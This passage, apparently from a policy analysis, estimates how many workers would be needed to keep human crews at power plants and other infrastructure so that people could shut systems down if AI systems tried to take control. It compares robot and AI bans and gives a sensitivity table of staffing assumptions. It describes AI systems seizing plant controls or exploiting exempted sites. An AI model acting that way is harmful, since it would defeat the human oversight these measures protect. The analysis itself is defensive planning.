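A ban on AI also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be present, since a company could comply by running a plant on conventional automation with an empty control room. That would make it harder for AI systems to take control, but no crew would be there to shut the plant down. Under a ban on robots, people would do the repairs, but an AI program could still run the plant and tell them what to do. A country that wanted people both operating and repairing the plant would need both bans, or a ban on robots together with a minimum number of operators.

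The demographic objection to a robot ban is weak at first, because the ban takes nobody from other work until robots could do these jobs. Employers could also give each worker better tools, which might reduce the number of workers needed. But it is hard to decide which tools count as robots. If remote-controlled cranes were legal, a few people might handle the cargo of a whole coast, and an AI system that took over the controls would hardly need those people.

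The objection could become strong later because the number of workers needed depends on the amount of work. If the country's infrastructure grew tenfold and productivity stayed the same, 540,000 workers would become 5.4 million, or 3.2 percent of today's labor force. Including truck drivers would bring even today's total to 3.8 million. Legislators could keep the number down by exempting new sites or a few of the most labor-intensive jobs, but AI systems could then rely on whatever was exempt.

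### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the design with licensed operators at 1,000 large power plants, which needs 12,500 workers, and changes one assumption in each row.

| Change | Workers | Compared with 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 plants instead of 1,000 | 250,000 | 20 times |
| 5,000 plants instead of 1,000 | 62,500 | 5 times |
| Four people present instead of two | 25,000 | 2 times |
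| French coverage factor of 6.15 instead of 5 | 15,375 | 1.2 times |
| Reserve of 50 percent instead of 25 | 15,000 | 1.2 times |
| No reserve | 10,000 | 0.8 times |
| Staffed only during a 40-hour week | 3,000 | 0.24 times |
| One crew for five plants | 2,500 | 0.2 times |

The number of sites affects the total number of workers most, and it is also the factor that the law's wording can change most easily. Lowering the size at which a power plant counts as large could add thousands of plants. Sharing crews and limiting hours reduce the number of workers most, but both leave plants empty part of the time. Working conditions and the reserve make little difference to the total, so a mandate with generous leave and plenty of trainees would still need few workers.

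The number of workers a mandate needs can depend as much on the duty it assigns as on the number of sites, but changing the duty usually changes the sites too. For example, a mandate that relied on the country's 131,000 power-line workers instead of power plant operators would need about ten times as many people, spread along every power line.

If the labor force fell by 30 percent, the mandate would still need 12,500 workers, and their share of the labor force would rise from 0.0073 to 0.0105 percent. Putting a third person on duty at every plant would raise the share slightly more, to 0.0110 percent, even if the labor force didn't shrink.
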